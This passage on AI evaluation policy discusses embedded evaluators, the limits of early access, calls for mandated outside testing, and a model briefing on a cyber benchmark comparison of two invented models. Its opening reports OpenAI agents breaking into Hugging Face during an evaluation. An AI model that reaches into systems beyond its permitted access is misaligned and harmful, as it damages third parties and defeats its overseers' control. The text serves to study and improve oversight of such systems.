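Another proposal is to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late. Its main example is from July, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Apollo says the problem arose in development, long before a final test could have caught it. Embedded evaluators could also check how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs.

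Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing is strong. Embedding evaluators does less to help officials compare competing models. An evaluator inside Anthropic might learn a great deal about Claude without being able to test GPT-6.2 Astra under the same conditions. If each company has its own evaluator with its own methods, officials could get two detailed reports that they can't compare.

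Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results of such access useful. The claim in its title is correct, since METR had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still couldn't produce a robust time horizon, and SecureBio had access to Astra for only four working days. Access produces useful evidence when the evaluator has enough time, records what it did and can publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval. For comparisons, evaluators at different companies should also run some of the same tests.

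NPR reports that no law currently requires outside evaluation, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate the terms of evaluations, and he wants the law to require them. A mandate could guarantee evaluators enough time and the right to publish, which voluntary access doesn't. It would also increase demand for evaluators, and only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, so the law would probably have to start with the most capable models.

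### A briefing an official could use

Suppose a company announces: "Alder achieves 62% on our cyber benchmark, a 10.7% improvement over Birch." Both models and all the numbers in this example are invented. An official must decide whether to put stricter access rules on Alder than on Birch, and a government institute has repeated the test. Its briefing might read:

> The test results don't justify stricter access rules for Alder than for Birch. Alder solved 124 of 200 cyber tasks and Birch solved 112, but that lead of six percentage points could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a one-point lead for Birch to a 13-point lead for Alder, so we can't say that the models are equal either. We tested both models from 23 to 27 November, in the versions their developers plan to release, with the same tools, the same computing budget and one attempt per task. We switched off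 their safeguards, and nobody defended the target systems, so the scores don't show what the public could get from either product or how likely an attack is. Both companies plan to offer their models to anyone, so the strength of the safeguards, which we have not tested, matters more to this decision than the gap in scores. We recommend treating the models alike for now and testing both sets of safeguards in the same way, which would take 20 working days. We would reconsider if Alder's safeguards proved much easier to bypass, or if a larger test showed a clear lead in dangerous skills. Detecting a true six-point gap reliably would take about 560 tasks. One of our reviewers thinks the tasks are too simple to represent real attacks. Neither company paid for this work or edited this briefing.
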